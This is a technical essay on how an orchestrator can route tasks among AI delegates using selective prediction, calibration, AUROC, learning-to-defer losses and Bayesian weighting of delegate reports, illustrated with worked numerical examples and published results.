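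On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this turned a network that was right 93.5% of the time into one with a guaranteed error rate below 1% on the 79% of images it answered. On ImageNet, where an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% on the 59% of images answered. Each guarantee had at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. On images that the algorithm hadn't used, the error rate stayed within the bound for every target tested.

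An orchestrator will often have too few records for a useful guarantee. With 1,000 past tasks, a 2% target and 95% certainty, the algorithm would require 263 accepted tasks with no errors. Delegate B made 4 errors on its 75 unflagged tasks. Even if we fix the threshold in advance instead of searching for it, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 12%, over twice the 5.3% observed.

The guarantee also assumes that past and future tasks are independent draws from the same distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv met this assumption by splitting one collection of images at random. An orchestrator breaks the assumption whenever it takes on a new codebase, rewrites its briefs or switches to a new version of the delegate. The tasks within a job aren't independent either, since one mistaken brief can cause ten wrong answers. The guarantee covers only the average over accepted tasks, so a delegate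 could meet a 2% error target and still get every question about currency units wrong, if such questions were rare.

### How well current agents predict their own failures

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, measured reliability separately from success for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from March 2024 to May 2026. Its twelve measures fall into four groups, which the researchers derived from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

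- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is whether performance survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence forecasts its success, measured by calibration, AUROC and the Brier score.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

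The agents attempted two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that passed an earlier check for grading errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. After each attempt, it reviewed its record of the work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

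Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They handled broken tools well but reworded requests less well. Newer models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Calibration improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

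The *Benchmark* page for GAIA on Princeton's online dashboard lists two agents much like A and B. The most accurate agent, which Princeton's *Provider* page for Google identifies as Gemini 3.5 Flash, was right 79.2% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.57, not far above chance. The agent with the highest overall reliability was right 68.5% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.80. The three most accurate agents on the list had an average AUROC of 0.64, and the other twelve averaged 0.74. This may be partly because an agent that can solve the tasks that look hard fails mainly on those that look easy.

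Accuracy and discrimination can also improve together. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.57. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.72 for its successor. But these results cover only 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5's failures amount to about five tasks' worth, which is very few for measuring discrimination. When Rabanser and colleagues plotted how accuracy changed as agents declined their least confident answers, most agents on τ-bench looked no better than if they had declined at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The GAIA figures deserve more weight than those from τ-bench.

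The study's headline score for predictability also depends partly on accuracy, because it is one minus the Brier score. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 and the more reliable agent scored 0.84, a small gap for two agents with such different AUROCs. If each agent had reported its own average accuracy every time, Gemini would have scored 0.84 and the other agent 0.78. Gemini's actual confidence reports therefore did worse than a constant, while the other agent's did better. An orchestrator that needs useful warnings should use the AUROC instead of the headline score.

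Greater accuracy might eventually make a delegate's self-knowledge unimportant. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. The accuracy needed to choose between two particular delegates can be much lower. Delegate B lets four errors through, so a delegate with no self-knowledge but more than 96% accuracy would beat it whatever the penalty for an error. If the penalty is 5, accuracy above 91% is enough.

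### Separating discrimination from accuracy

Researchers often summarise a risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. A common objection is that the AURC mixes accuracy with discrimination.

Suppose one delegate is right on 95% of tasks and has no discrimination. Its curve is flat at 5%, so its AURC is 0.05. Another is right on only 70%, but it always has more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It makes no errors until coverage reaches 70%. After that, its selective risk at coverage *c* is 1 − 0.7/*c*, which rises to 30% at full coverage. For a perfect ranking with overall error rate *r*, the area comes to

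*r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*),

which for *r* = 0.3 is also 0.05. The AURC can't tell these two delegates apart, although one has no self-knowledge and the other has perfect discrimination.

Princeton's *Methodology* page describes a correction that first subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers, which leaves the excess AURC. It then divides this by the excess AURC of a random ranking and subtracts the result from one. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, whatever the accuracy. A delegate that is more confident when it is wrong would do worse than random, although the page treats random ranking as the worst case.

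Psychologists make this separation differently, using signal detection theory. As Liu and colleagues explain in their survey, *d*′ measures skill at the task itself, such as telling true statements from false ones, and meta-*d*′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Dividing meta-*d*′ by *d*′ gives the M-ratio, which shows how good a model's self-knowledge is for its level of skill. This works for questions with two possible answers, but it is hard to say what *d*′ would mean for writing a refund function.

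These corrections help a researcher who wants to know whether a model has self-knowledge. An orchestrator choosing a delegate also needs to consider accuracy, because every error that gets through adds to its costs. In the earlier example, the AURC is 0.15 for A and 0.08 for B, and the corrected scores are 0 and 0.74. B scores better on both measures, but neither takes account of prices, and A has the lower total cost whenever an error costs less than 2.3. The AURC also gives every level of coverage equal weight, while the orchestrator works at only one or two of them. The orchestrator would do better to estimate each delegate's total cost using its own values of *e* and *h*.

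### Why better calibration may not help

Recalibrating a delegate's confidence without changing how it ranks its answers leaves both the risk-coverage curve and the AUROC unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv likewise note that their confidence scores needn't be true probabilities as long as they rank answers well.

Some changes improve calibration but make selective prediction worse. If Delegate B learned to report 78% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the orchestrator could no longer tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. With a loss of 5 for each error and 1 for each task handed back, Chow's rule requires 80% confidence to accept an answer. The orchestrator would therefore hand back all 100 tasks, for a total loss of 100 instead of 45.

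Real agents can also be well calibrated but bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, or the reverse. The least accurate agent listed on GAIA was right 12.9% of the time and had the worst calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.62. But it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones than Gemini 3.5 Flash, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.57, even though Gemini's calibration error was 0.21. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models have become better at estimating their overall success rate on GAIA but no better at predicting which tasks they will fail. Users then get a realistic average with no warning about particular answers, which the researchers say creates a false sense of reliability.

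Calibration still matters when the orchestrator has no track record for a delegate and applies Chow's rule to its stated confidence. It also matters when the orchestrator compares the stated confidence of different delegates, as it must if they bid for tasks based on their own estimates.

If stated confidence ranks answers badly, another signal may work better, such as how much working a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Zellinger had reasoning models decline questions on which their working ran long. This raised accuracy on the remaining questions to over 99% for Qwen3 235B and to 97% for DeepSeek R1, but it did not improve accuracy for OpenAI's o3. A signal that works for one delegate may be useless for another, so the orchestrator has to test it on each.

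There is also a theoretical objection to relying on a delegate's confidence. Mao reports that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argue that declining whenever confidence falls below a threshold is generally not the best rule, unless the model already makes the best possible predictions. They propose training a second function, a rejector, alongside the model to decide when to decline. Mao treats declining as a special case of a wider problem, in which a learned rule assigns each task to one of several experts.

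## The case for a router that learns each delegate's limits

A router can learn where a delegate fails even when the delegate can't learn this itself. If a delegate confuses minutes with hours, as in the example from Dey and colleagues, a router with a record of the delegate's errors could send time-conversion questions elsewhere and keep using the delegate for the rest. On this view, the orchestrator chooses delegates for their skill and relies on a separate router to track their limits. The research behind this idea is called learning to defer.

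### When the fallback also makes mistakes

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to handing a task back. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued in *Predict Responsibly* that this penalty should vary, because whoever receives the task makes more mistakes on some tasks than on others. In their example, a model that checks for melanoma can pass a patient to a doctor. The model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so a rule based on its confidence would pass those patients on. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor is especially good at diagnosing some other type of case, the model should pass those patients on even when its confidence is fairly high.

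Madras and colleagues wrote this as a loss for the whole system. Let *s* be 1 if the model passes a case on and 0 if it answers. The loss on that case is

(1 − *s*) × (the model's loss) + *s* × (the doctor's loss).

Earlier methods used a constant in place of the doctor's loss. This is equivalent to using the doctor's actual loss if the doctor does equally well on every case, for instance by always being right. In simulations with biased and inconsistent decision-makers, Madras and colleagues found that training models on the full loss made the whole system more accurate, fairer or both.

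This limits what a delegate's self-knowledge can achieve. Even a delegate that knows its exact chance of being right can't compare itself with the fallback, because it doesn't know how the fallback would do on the same task. A router with records of both can compare them.

### The best rule, and a loss that can learn it

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best rule for one model and one expert: defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on this input as the model's best answer. With several delegates and different fees, the same reasoning sends the task to the delegate with the lowest expected cost,

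(1 − *p*ⱼ(*x*)) × *e* + *c*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ(*x*) is delegate *j*'s chance of being right on task *x*, *e* is the cost of an error and *c*ⱼ is the delegate's fee.

A router that knows how often each delegate is right on each type of question doesn't need them to report their confidence. Suppose an error costs $5, a cheap delegate charges $0.10 per question and an expensive one charges $0.80. On a question about page layout, the cheap delegate is right 90% of the time and the expensive one 95%. Their expected costs are $0.60 and $1.05, so the router picks the cheap one. On a question about stored prices, they are right 70% and 90% of the time. Their expected costs are $1.60 and $1.30, so the router picks the expensive one.

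The router has to learn the chances *p*ⱼ(*x*) from past tasks. The obvious quantity to minimise in training is the 0–1 deferral loss, which is 1 if whoever handled the task got it wrong and 0 otherwise, but this loss is hard to minimise. Training adjusts the router's parameters in small steps, in whichever direction lowers the loss. A small step usually changes none of the router's decisions, so the loss stays the same and doesn't indicate which direction to take. When a step does change a decision, the loss jumps. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently for large problems.

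Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function chosen so that minimising it leads to good decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total probability of 1 among the answers and the option to defer. If *q*ᵧ is the share of the true answer and *q*⊥ the share of deferring, the loss on a training example is

−log *q*ᵧ − [expert was right] × log *q*⊥,

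where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not.

A surrogate is consistent if driving it to its minimum produces the best possible decisions, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. We can check this for one input. Let *η*ᵧ be the chance that *y* is the true answer and *α* the chance that the expert is right. The expected loss is −Σ *η*ᵧ log *q*ᵧ − *α* log *q*⊥, which is smallest when the shares are proportional to their weights:

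*q*ᵧ = *η*ᵧ/(1 + *α*) and *q*⊥ = *α*/(1 + *α*).

Each option's chance of being right is divided by the same total, so the option most likely to be right has the largest share. If two answers have chances of 60% and 40% and the expert is right 80% of the time, the shares are 33%, 22% and 44%, and the model defers to the expert.

Training the parts separately can go wrong when the model is less flexible. Mozannar and Sontag describe a classifier that can draw only straight boundaries and data with two groups of cases, one of which the expert handles perfectly. A classifier trained without regard to the expert is fitted to both groups and fits neither. It should leave the expert's group to the expert and fit only the other. Their own loss isn't guaranteed to find that solution either. Mao reports a later proof that minimising this loss may fail to find a rule that makes no errors, even when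 the model can represent one. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the versions for several experts have the same problem.

### Routing among delegates that can't be retrained

An orchestrator usually has to take its delegates as they are. In the two-stage form of learning to defer, the delegates are already trained and only the router learns, so the question of how a classifier should adapt to an expert doesn't come up. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give a standard surrogate for this case. Let *c*ⱼ now be the total cost of using delegate *j* on a training task, including any error, and let *C* be at least as large as any such cost. The router gives each delegate a share *q*ⱼ, and the loss is

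−Σ (*C* − *c*ⱼ) log *q*ⱼ, summing over the delegates.

Delegates that did the task cheaply get more weight, and the best shares are proportional to *C* minus each delegate's expected cost.

The paper also proves a limit on how much imperfect training can hurt. If the router's surrogate loss is within *u* of the minimum, its expected cost per task is within 2√(*Cu*) of the best possible. With *C* = 1, a gap of 0.01 in surrogate loss guarantees only that the expected cost is within 0.2 of the best possible. To guarantee 0.02, the gap has to shrink to 0.0001. Real routers may do much better than the bound, but consistency is little help in predicting how good a router will be after a thousand training tasks.

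Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues applied the two-stage approach to questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage. A small language model on a phone handles the easy questions, and the router sends the others to specialised models elsewhere. On three datasets, this approach gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than always using one model or following earlier routing rules. It also avoids the delay that cascades add by trying one model after another. Agarwal and colleagues' router for tool use works in much the same way.

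A drawback of choosing a delegate before work starts is that the router has no answer to evaluate. For example, it can't predict from the question "How does the shop store prices?" that the delegate will open an outdated module.

### When adding delegates makes the system worse

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can make a trained router perform worse, although an ideal router would ignore any expert that didn't help. They trained an image classifier together with its router on ImageNet and gave it simulated experts on dog breeds. The system's error rate rose from 42.7% with four experts to 48.0% with twenty. With another common surrogate loss, it rose from 45.8% to 66.6%.

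The multi-expert version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds a term for every expert that got the example right, so the divisor in the formula for the shares becomes 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose the classifier's top two labels have chances of 60% and 30%, and every expert is right 80% of the time. With one expert, the labels' shares are 33% and 17%. With twenty, the divisor is 17 and the shares are 3.5% and 1.8%. The order is still correct, so the loss is still consistent, but the gap has shrunk from 17 points to less than 2. A model trained on limited data therefore confuses the labels more easily, which the researchers call underfitting.

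Their fix, PiCCE (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert), adds a term for only one expert per example, the one that the router already scores highest among those who were right. The divisor becomes 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right, so it can't exceed 2. With twenty dog experts, the error rate was 41.3%. PiCCE also helped with human experts, though not always enough to make a larger pool worthwhile. On the MiceBone image dataset, going from two experts to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with the old loss and lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE. On the Chaoyang dataset, the error rate rose from 1.3% to 3.4% with the old loss and from 1.2% to 2.0% with PiCCE.

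Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that when several experts are right, PiCCE raises the score of one and lowers the scores of the others, so a small early lead can become permanent. In a simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE's router never chose the specialist on examples that the specialist and a rival both got right. Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no predictor for each expert to estimate the chance that the expert will be right. Its router chose the specialist with probability 0.994.

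The separate predictors also stayed accurate when the researchers added redundant experts. On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, the system using separate predictors was right on 91.9% of images, compared with 85.9% for PiCCE, 71.2% for the old loss, and 90.8% for a classifier that never deferred. The differences were much smaller with real people. With 20 human annotations per image, the separate predictors reached 96.2%, and the five other methods between 94.6% and 96.0%.

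The underfitting harms a classifier that learns alongside the router, so it should mostly not affect an orchestrator with only fixed delegates. Separate predictors are still a sensible design for such an orchestrator because, if each predictor is its own network, adding a delegate means training only one new predictor.

### Choosing what the delegate gets to read

A delegate may fail because its brief left something out. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* introduces a setting in which the router chooses both a delegate and a source of extra information before seeing what the source contains. The best rule finds the option with the lowest expected loss for each delegate, including no extra information, and then compares the delegates.

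Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and fetching the shop's database migration notes carries a penalty of 0.10. One delegate errs on 30% of questions without the notes and 5% with them, so its expected penalty is 0.30 without the notes and 0.15 with them. A second delegate errs on 20% either way, so its expected penalty is 0.20 without the notes and 0.30 with them. The best choice is the first delegate with the notes, at 0.15. A router that picked the better unaided delegate before considering the notes would choose the second, at 0.20.

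The paper shows that one natural way to train such a router, using separate scores for the delegate and the information and multiplying their losses, can fail even with perfect training. Suppose the first delegate has a cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first delegate without extra information. But with exponential losses, training ranks each delegate by 2√(*uv*), where *u* and *v* are its two costs. That gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the router picks the second because the first delegate's high cost with extra information counts against it, even though nobody would buy that information.

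The paper's own method starts with a reference delegate whose unaided result is recorded for every training task. For every other combination of delegate and information source, it estimates one error rate for tasks the reference got right and another for tasks it got wrong. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference fails 20% of the time, the combination's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. The method can then learn something even from training tasks for which nobody bought the extra information. On development data from two datasets, including the fact-checking set FEVER, it had the lowest average loss at every fee tested when it was trained with access to all the sources.

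An orchestrator gives a delegate extra information through the brief. Its track records should include the brief along with the result. Otherwise, it may mark down a good delegate for failing a task that no delegate could have done with the context supplied.

### Treating a delegate's report as evidence

The methods above choose a delegate and then accept its answer. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose that an orchestrator should also decide how much to believe each answer. They argue that the system directing language models should reason by the rules of probability, though the models themselves don't need to. The orchestrator keeps probabilities for whatever matters to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests or which of three faults caused an outage. It treats each delegate's message much as a navigation system treats a noisy sensor reading.

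If *r*(*h*) is the orchestrator's belief in hypothesis *h*, then after message *z* from delegate *i*,

new *r*(*h*) ∝ old *r*(*h*) × *p*ᵢ(*z* | *h*)^*α*ᵢ.

Here *p*ᵢ(*z* | *h*) is the chance that the delegate would send this message if *h* were true. The orchestrator learns this chance from past tasks. The weight *α*ᵢ reflects the delegate's reliability, and a weight below 1 makes the message count for less.

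In the refund case, suppose the orchestrator initially assigns equal probability to euros and cents. In its records, this reader reports euros 90% of the time when a database stores euros. When a database stores cents, the reader reports euros 20% of the time, because it sometimes opens an outdated module. The reader now reports euros. With a weight of 1, the two hypotheses score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the probability of euros rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82%.

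The reader stated its answer without any doubt, but the orchestrator still sees an 18% chance that the answer is wrong. If it assumes euros, it risks overpaying the first customer by €1,980, an expected loss of about €360. Opening one live module costs far less. Even if the orchestrator were 99.9% sure of euros, the expected loss would be about €2, which is probably still enough to justify the check. Papamarkou and colleagues propose the general rule that an orchestrator should ask another delegate, run a tool or call a person when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Calculating that benefit exactly would require planning over every possible sequence of later questions, so they suggest looking only one step ahead.

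The weights matter most when several reports share a cause. The reader's report multiplied the odds on euros by 4.5. If the orchestrator ran the reader ten times, got "euros" every time and treated the reports as independent, the odds would reach 3.4 million to one. But if every run opens the same outdated module, ten reports contain no more evidence than one. A weight of 0.1 on each would bring the odds back to 4.5 to one. Real reports fall between these extremes, and the paper lists how to combine them as an open problem.

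Papamarkou and colleagues also suggest setting the weights from each delegate's past errors, but their formula adds up a delegate's losses over all its tasks, so frequent use lowers its weight. A delegate with an average loss of 0.2 over 100 tasks has a total loss of 20. One with an average loss of 0.5 over 10 tasks has a total of 5, so it gets a higher weight even though it is worse. Averaging the losses would fix this.

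An orchestrator of this kind can use both self-knowledge and outside records, because the delegate's message can include its stated confidence. Learning what each confidence level has meant in the past corrects for poor calibration, as it did for Delegate B. But when a delegate always states the same confidence, as Delegate A does, that figure leaves the orchestrator's belief unchanged.

The paper offers design patterns but no experiments. It acknowledges that prompts and fixed workflows do well on short or low-stakes jobs, and that there is little evidence that their lack of explicit probabilities hurts their performance. Its case rests on long jobs with serious mistakes, where nobody has yet shown how much a more complex system would help.

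### The records a router needs

To learn each delegate's limits, a router needs to know how past tasks turned out. The standard way to train a router to choose among several experts uses every expert's answer to every training task, along with the correct answer. At the prices Mehta measured, putting 1,000 software repairs through both GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet would cost about $3,900. Software repairs come with tests, but for a summary of 30 documents, someone has to judge each delegate's version, and a router trained on careless judgements will learn the judge's mistakes.

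The records also go out of date. The models that Rabanser and colleagues tested came out about once every five months per company. A router's estimates describe the version it trained on, and the next version may fail on different tasks. A new version's own confidence, by contrast, is available on the first day, although the orchestrator still has to find out whether that confidence is reliable.

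A harder problem is that the router may not have the information it needs to judge a task's difficulty. Much of the work on deferral uses images, where the router gets the same input as the expert. In a long agent job, the difficulty may lie in a file that nobody has opened yet or in an instruction from 50 steps earlier. Even on ordinary benchmark questions, the routers that Lu and colleagues tested fell well short of perfect choices. The Bayesian proposal instead requires the orchestrator to turn pages of free text into a probability, which Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. They recommend learning the conversion from past messages and outcomes, checking it on new tasks, and giving messages less weight when the conversion starts to drift.

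### Learning while the delegates change

A router can also keep learning while in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the set of available experts change from one task to the next and allows each expert's reliability to drift. The router gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right, so it doesn't need every expert's answer to every task. It usually takes the option with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, because otherwise it would learn nothing more about options it had stopped using.

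Dang and colleagues measure success by regret, the router's extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. Under their assumptions, regret over *T* tasks grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), so the guaranteed average loss per task approaches that of the best rule, but halving the guaranteed gap takes eight times as many tasks. The method covers only routers that score options by a weighted sum of the task's features. Experts come and go from a known list, so a newly released model joins it without a history. Random choices also suit only work that the orchestrator can throw away, such as drafts.

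*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with no labelled tasks. It decides whether to accept a language model's answer or send the question to a human expert, who is always right but may have a queue. The system receives only a confidence level, such as how many of the model's repeated attempts agree, and not the question or the answer, so the length of the task is irrelevant. It uses Chow's decision rule, except that the penalty for sending a question to the expert rises as the queue grows.

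The system learns whether the model was right only on the questions it sends to the expert. So if early luck makes a confidence level look reliable, the system will accept those answers and never discover its mistake. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by acting on a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero for every confidence level and rises only as the expert confirms answers. They prove that the resulting regret is close to the lowest any method could achieve. In tests with Qwen models on mathematical and medical questions, accounting for the queue was essential whenever the expert couldn't keep up.

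Their formula gives the amount of checking required. Suppose the system will handle 50,000 questions and a wrong answer is ten times as bad as handing a question back, so the system should accept only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. The expert would have to check 126 answers at one confidence level and find no errors before the system accepted an answer at that level unchecked. Checking would start over with a new version of the model, unless the orchestrator assumed that it resembled the old one and carried over part of the record.

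The system receives only confidence levels, so it would learn to send all of Delegate A's questions to the expert, because 85% is less than 90%.

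## When a less accurate delegate with better self-knowledge wins

The three views first disagree on whether good self-knowledge can make up for lower accuracy. It did in the earlier example with 25 flagged answers, but that example had only two levels of confidence and a fixed penalty for handing a task back. Li and Steyvers (2025) derive a formula for the general case in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their formula is for a person who receives an answer from an AI system and either accepts it or relies on their own judgement, but it also applies to an orchestrator that accepts a delegate's answer or uses a fallback.

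### From confidence to combined accuracy

Let *θ* be the delegate's accuracy and *c* the fallback's. Li and Steyvers convert confidence into log-odds, logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 10% becomes −2.2. They assume that these log-odds follow a bell curve with mean *μ*₁ when the answer is right and another with mean *μ*₀ when it is wrong, both with standard deviation *σ*. The separation between the curves is

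*d* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)/*σ*.

If *d* is 0, the curves coincide and confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

The next step is to find the confidence at which the orchestrator should switch from the delegate to the fallback. Measure confidence on a scale *x* that has its zero halfway between the two means and *σ* as its unit. Right answers then centre on *d*/2 and wrong ones on −*d*/2. The ratio of the two curves' heights at *x* works out as e^(*dx*), so by Bayes' rule

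logit P(right | *x*) = logit *θ* + *dx*.

The orchestrator should accept the answer if this chance is at least *c*. The delegate and the fallback are equally good at the switch point,

*x*\* = (logit *c* − logit *θ*)/*d*.

What remains is to count the right answers. Write *r* for *x*\* − *d*/2. A share Φ(*r*) of the delegate's right answers falls below the switch point, as does a share Φ(*r* + *d*) of its wrong ones. The fallback takes over all of these tasks and gets a share *c* of them right. The orchestrator keeps the delegate's other right answers, so

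combined accuracy = *c*[*θ*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *θ*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *θ*[1 − Φ(*r*)],

where *r* = (logit *c* − logit *θ*)/*d* − *d*/2.

The result depends only on *c*, *θ* and *d*. The delegate's calibration doesn't affect it, because the derivation assumes the orchestrator already knows what each level of confidence means.

### Where the order flips

As before, Delegate A is more accurate and Delegate B has better self-knowledge. A is now right on 80% of tasks and has *d* = 0.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. B is right on 70% and has *d* = 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

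Suppose the fallback is right 70% of the time. For B, *r* is −1, so out of 100 tasks the orchestrator hands over 11 of B's 70 right answers and 25 of its 30 wrong ones. The fallback gets 25 of those 36 right, which brings the total to 84 with the 59 right answers the orchestrator kept. With A, the orchestrator hands over only 11 tasks, 7 of which A had right, and ends up with 81 right answers. The fallback adds 14 points to B's accuracy and less than one to A's.

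| Fallback's accuracy | Delegate A with fallback | Delegate B with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| 57% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| 80% | 83.2% | 88.3% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 93.1% |

B is the better choice only when the fallback's accuracy is above about 57%. Below that, B's warnings are still good, but the fallback gets too many of the flagged tasks wrong. With no useful fallback, the orchestrator should accept every answer, so the more accurate delegate is better. Li and Steyvers find the same result for a person who is right only 1% of the time. B's advantage also disappears when the fallback is nearly perfect, because the fallback should then get every task, whichever delegate the orchestrator has.

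A fee equal to a fraction *k* of the cost of an error lowers the value of handing over a task from *c* to *c* − *k*, as in Chow's rule. With the 70% fallback, B loses its lead once the fee exceeds about 13% of the cost of an error.

### A test with 110 people

Li and Steyvers tested the prediction on 110 people in the United States. Each watched 100 three-second animations of moving dots in four colours, always with 150 dots in one colour and 100 in each of the others. For each animation, participants said which colour was most common and rated their confidence, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. They then learned the correct answer.

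The researchers randomly assigned participants to five assistants, with 21 to 23 people for each. Four assistants were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The fifth was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The last column below shows the formula's result for each group's unaided accuracy. For the first assistant, whose confidence is uninformative, that result is the higher of the person's accuracy and the assistant's.

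| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People with the 55% assistant did better than people with any of the first three, even though those three were right 11 percentage points more often. The differences remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for whether each participant's first answer was right. The measured results were close to what the formula predicts, and fell furthest below it for the assistant that was both accurate and good at discrimination.

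The conditions suited the theory. The mix of colours was equally hard in every animation, so people and assistants had little reason to fail on the same ones. Participants also got feedback after every trial, which let them learn what the assistant's confidence meant.

### When the decider is a program

Li and Steyvers describe their formula as an upper bound for people because it assumes someone who uses all the information perfectly. A program can apply the switch point exactly every time and keep a table of how accurate answers at each confidence level have been. But the participants had already done the task themselves when they saw the advice, so they could fall back on their own answer without extra work, and they knew how confident they were in it. An orchestrator usually has to decide whether to spend resources on the fallback before seeing its answer.

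*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found the same reversal with a program deciding, in the cascades from Llama 3.1 405B to Qwen3 235B mentioned earlier. On the hardest questions of the MATH mathematics benchmark, the 405B model alone made more errors than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers set the confidence threshold on 250 questions and tested it on 250 others. The cascade that began with the 405B model clearly beat the one that began with the more accurate 70B model. It also beat Qwen alone in most of the cost settings tested, including some where an error cost $10,000. The $0.10 limit given earlier therefore applies mainly to the other cascades.

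### If the orchestrator misreads confidence

The formula assumes that the orchestrator knows how confidence maps to success. Suppose instead that it takes B's stated confidence at face value, and that B is overconfident, reporting 90% for answers that are 70% likely to be right, with the same shift in log-odds at every level. The orchestrator then keeps answers with as little as a 38% chance of being right. With the 70% fallback, combined accuracy drops from 84.3% to 82.2%, still better than A's 80.6%. If B reports 99% for the answers that are 70% likely to be right, combined accuracy falls to 74.0%. B loses its lead when it reports more than about 93% for them, and an orchestrator with no record of B's past results can't tell whether B is that overconfident.

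Knowing where the fallback does well can also remove much of the advantage of B's self-knowledge. Suppose the 70% fallback is right on 90% of page layout tasks and 50% of payment tasks, with equal numbers of each. If the orchestrator knows this, it can use a different switch point for each type. A with the fallback then reaches 85.1% and B with the fallback reaches 85.6%, so B's lead shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.5. This supports the case for a router, since when the fallback varies at least this much, a record of where it does well removes most of the reason to prefer B.

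### When the fallback fails on the same tasks

The formula also uses the same accuracy for the fallback whether the delegate was right or wrong, but models tend to fail on the same tasks.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* includes an exact expression for the error rate of a two-model cascade. If the first model hands over a share *h* of the questions and the models' own error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the cascade's error rate is

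(1 − *h*)*e*₁ + *he*₂ + Cov(handed over, second model wrong) − Cov(handed over, first model wrong).

The first two terms give the error rate if the program chose at random which questions to hand over. The third is the penalty when the questions handed over are also hard for the second model. The last is the benefit of the first model's self-knowledge, and this benefit was largest for the 405B model. For B with an independent 70% fallback, the first two terms total 30%, the penalty is zero and the benefit is 14.3 points, so the error rate is 15.7%.

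To add shared failures to our example, let *c*₁ be the fallback's accuracy on tasks the delegate gets right and *c*₀ its accuracy on tasks the delegate gets wrong. If the delegate's confidence doesn't help predict the fallback's success once we know whether the delegate is right, the orchestrator should keep an answer when the odds that it is right are at least *c*₀/(1 − *c*₁). We then replace logit *c* with ln(*c*₀/(1 − *c*₁)) in the formula for *r*, and use *c*₁ and *c*₀ to count the fallback's successes. In the table, the fallback's overall accuracy stays at 70% while the correlation between its successes and the delegate's varies.

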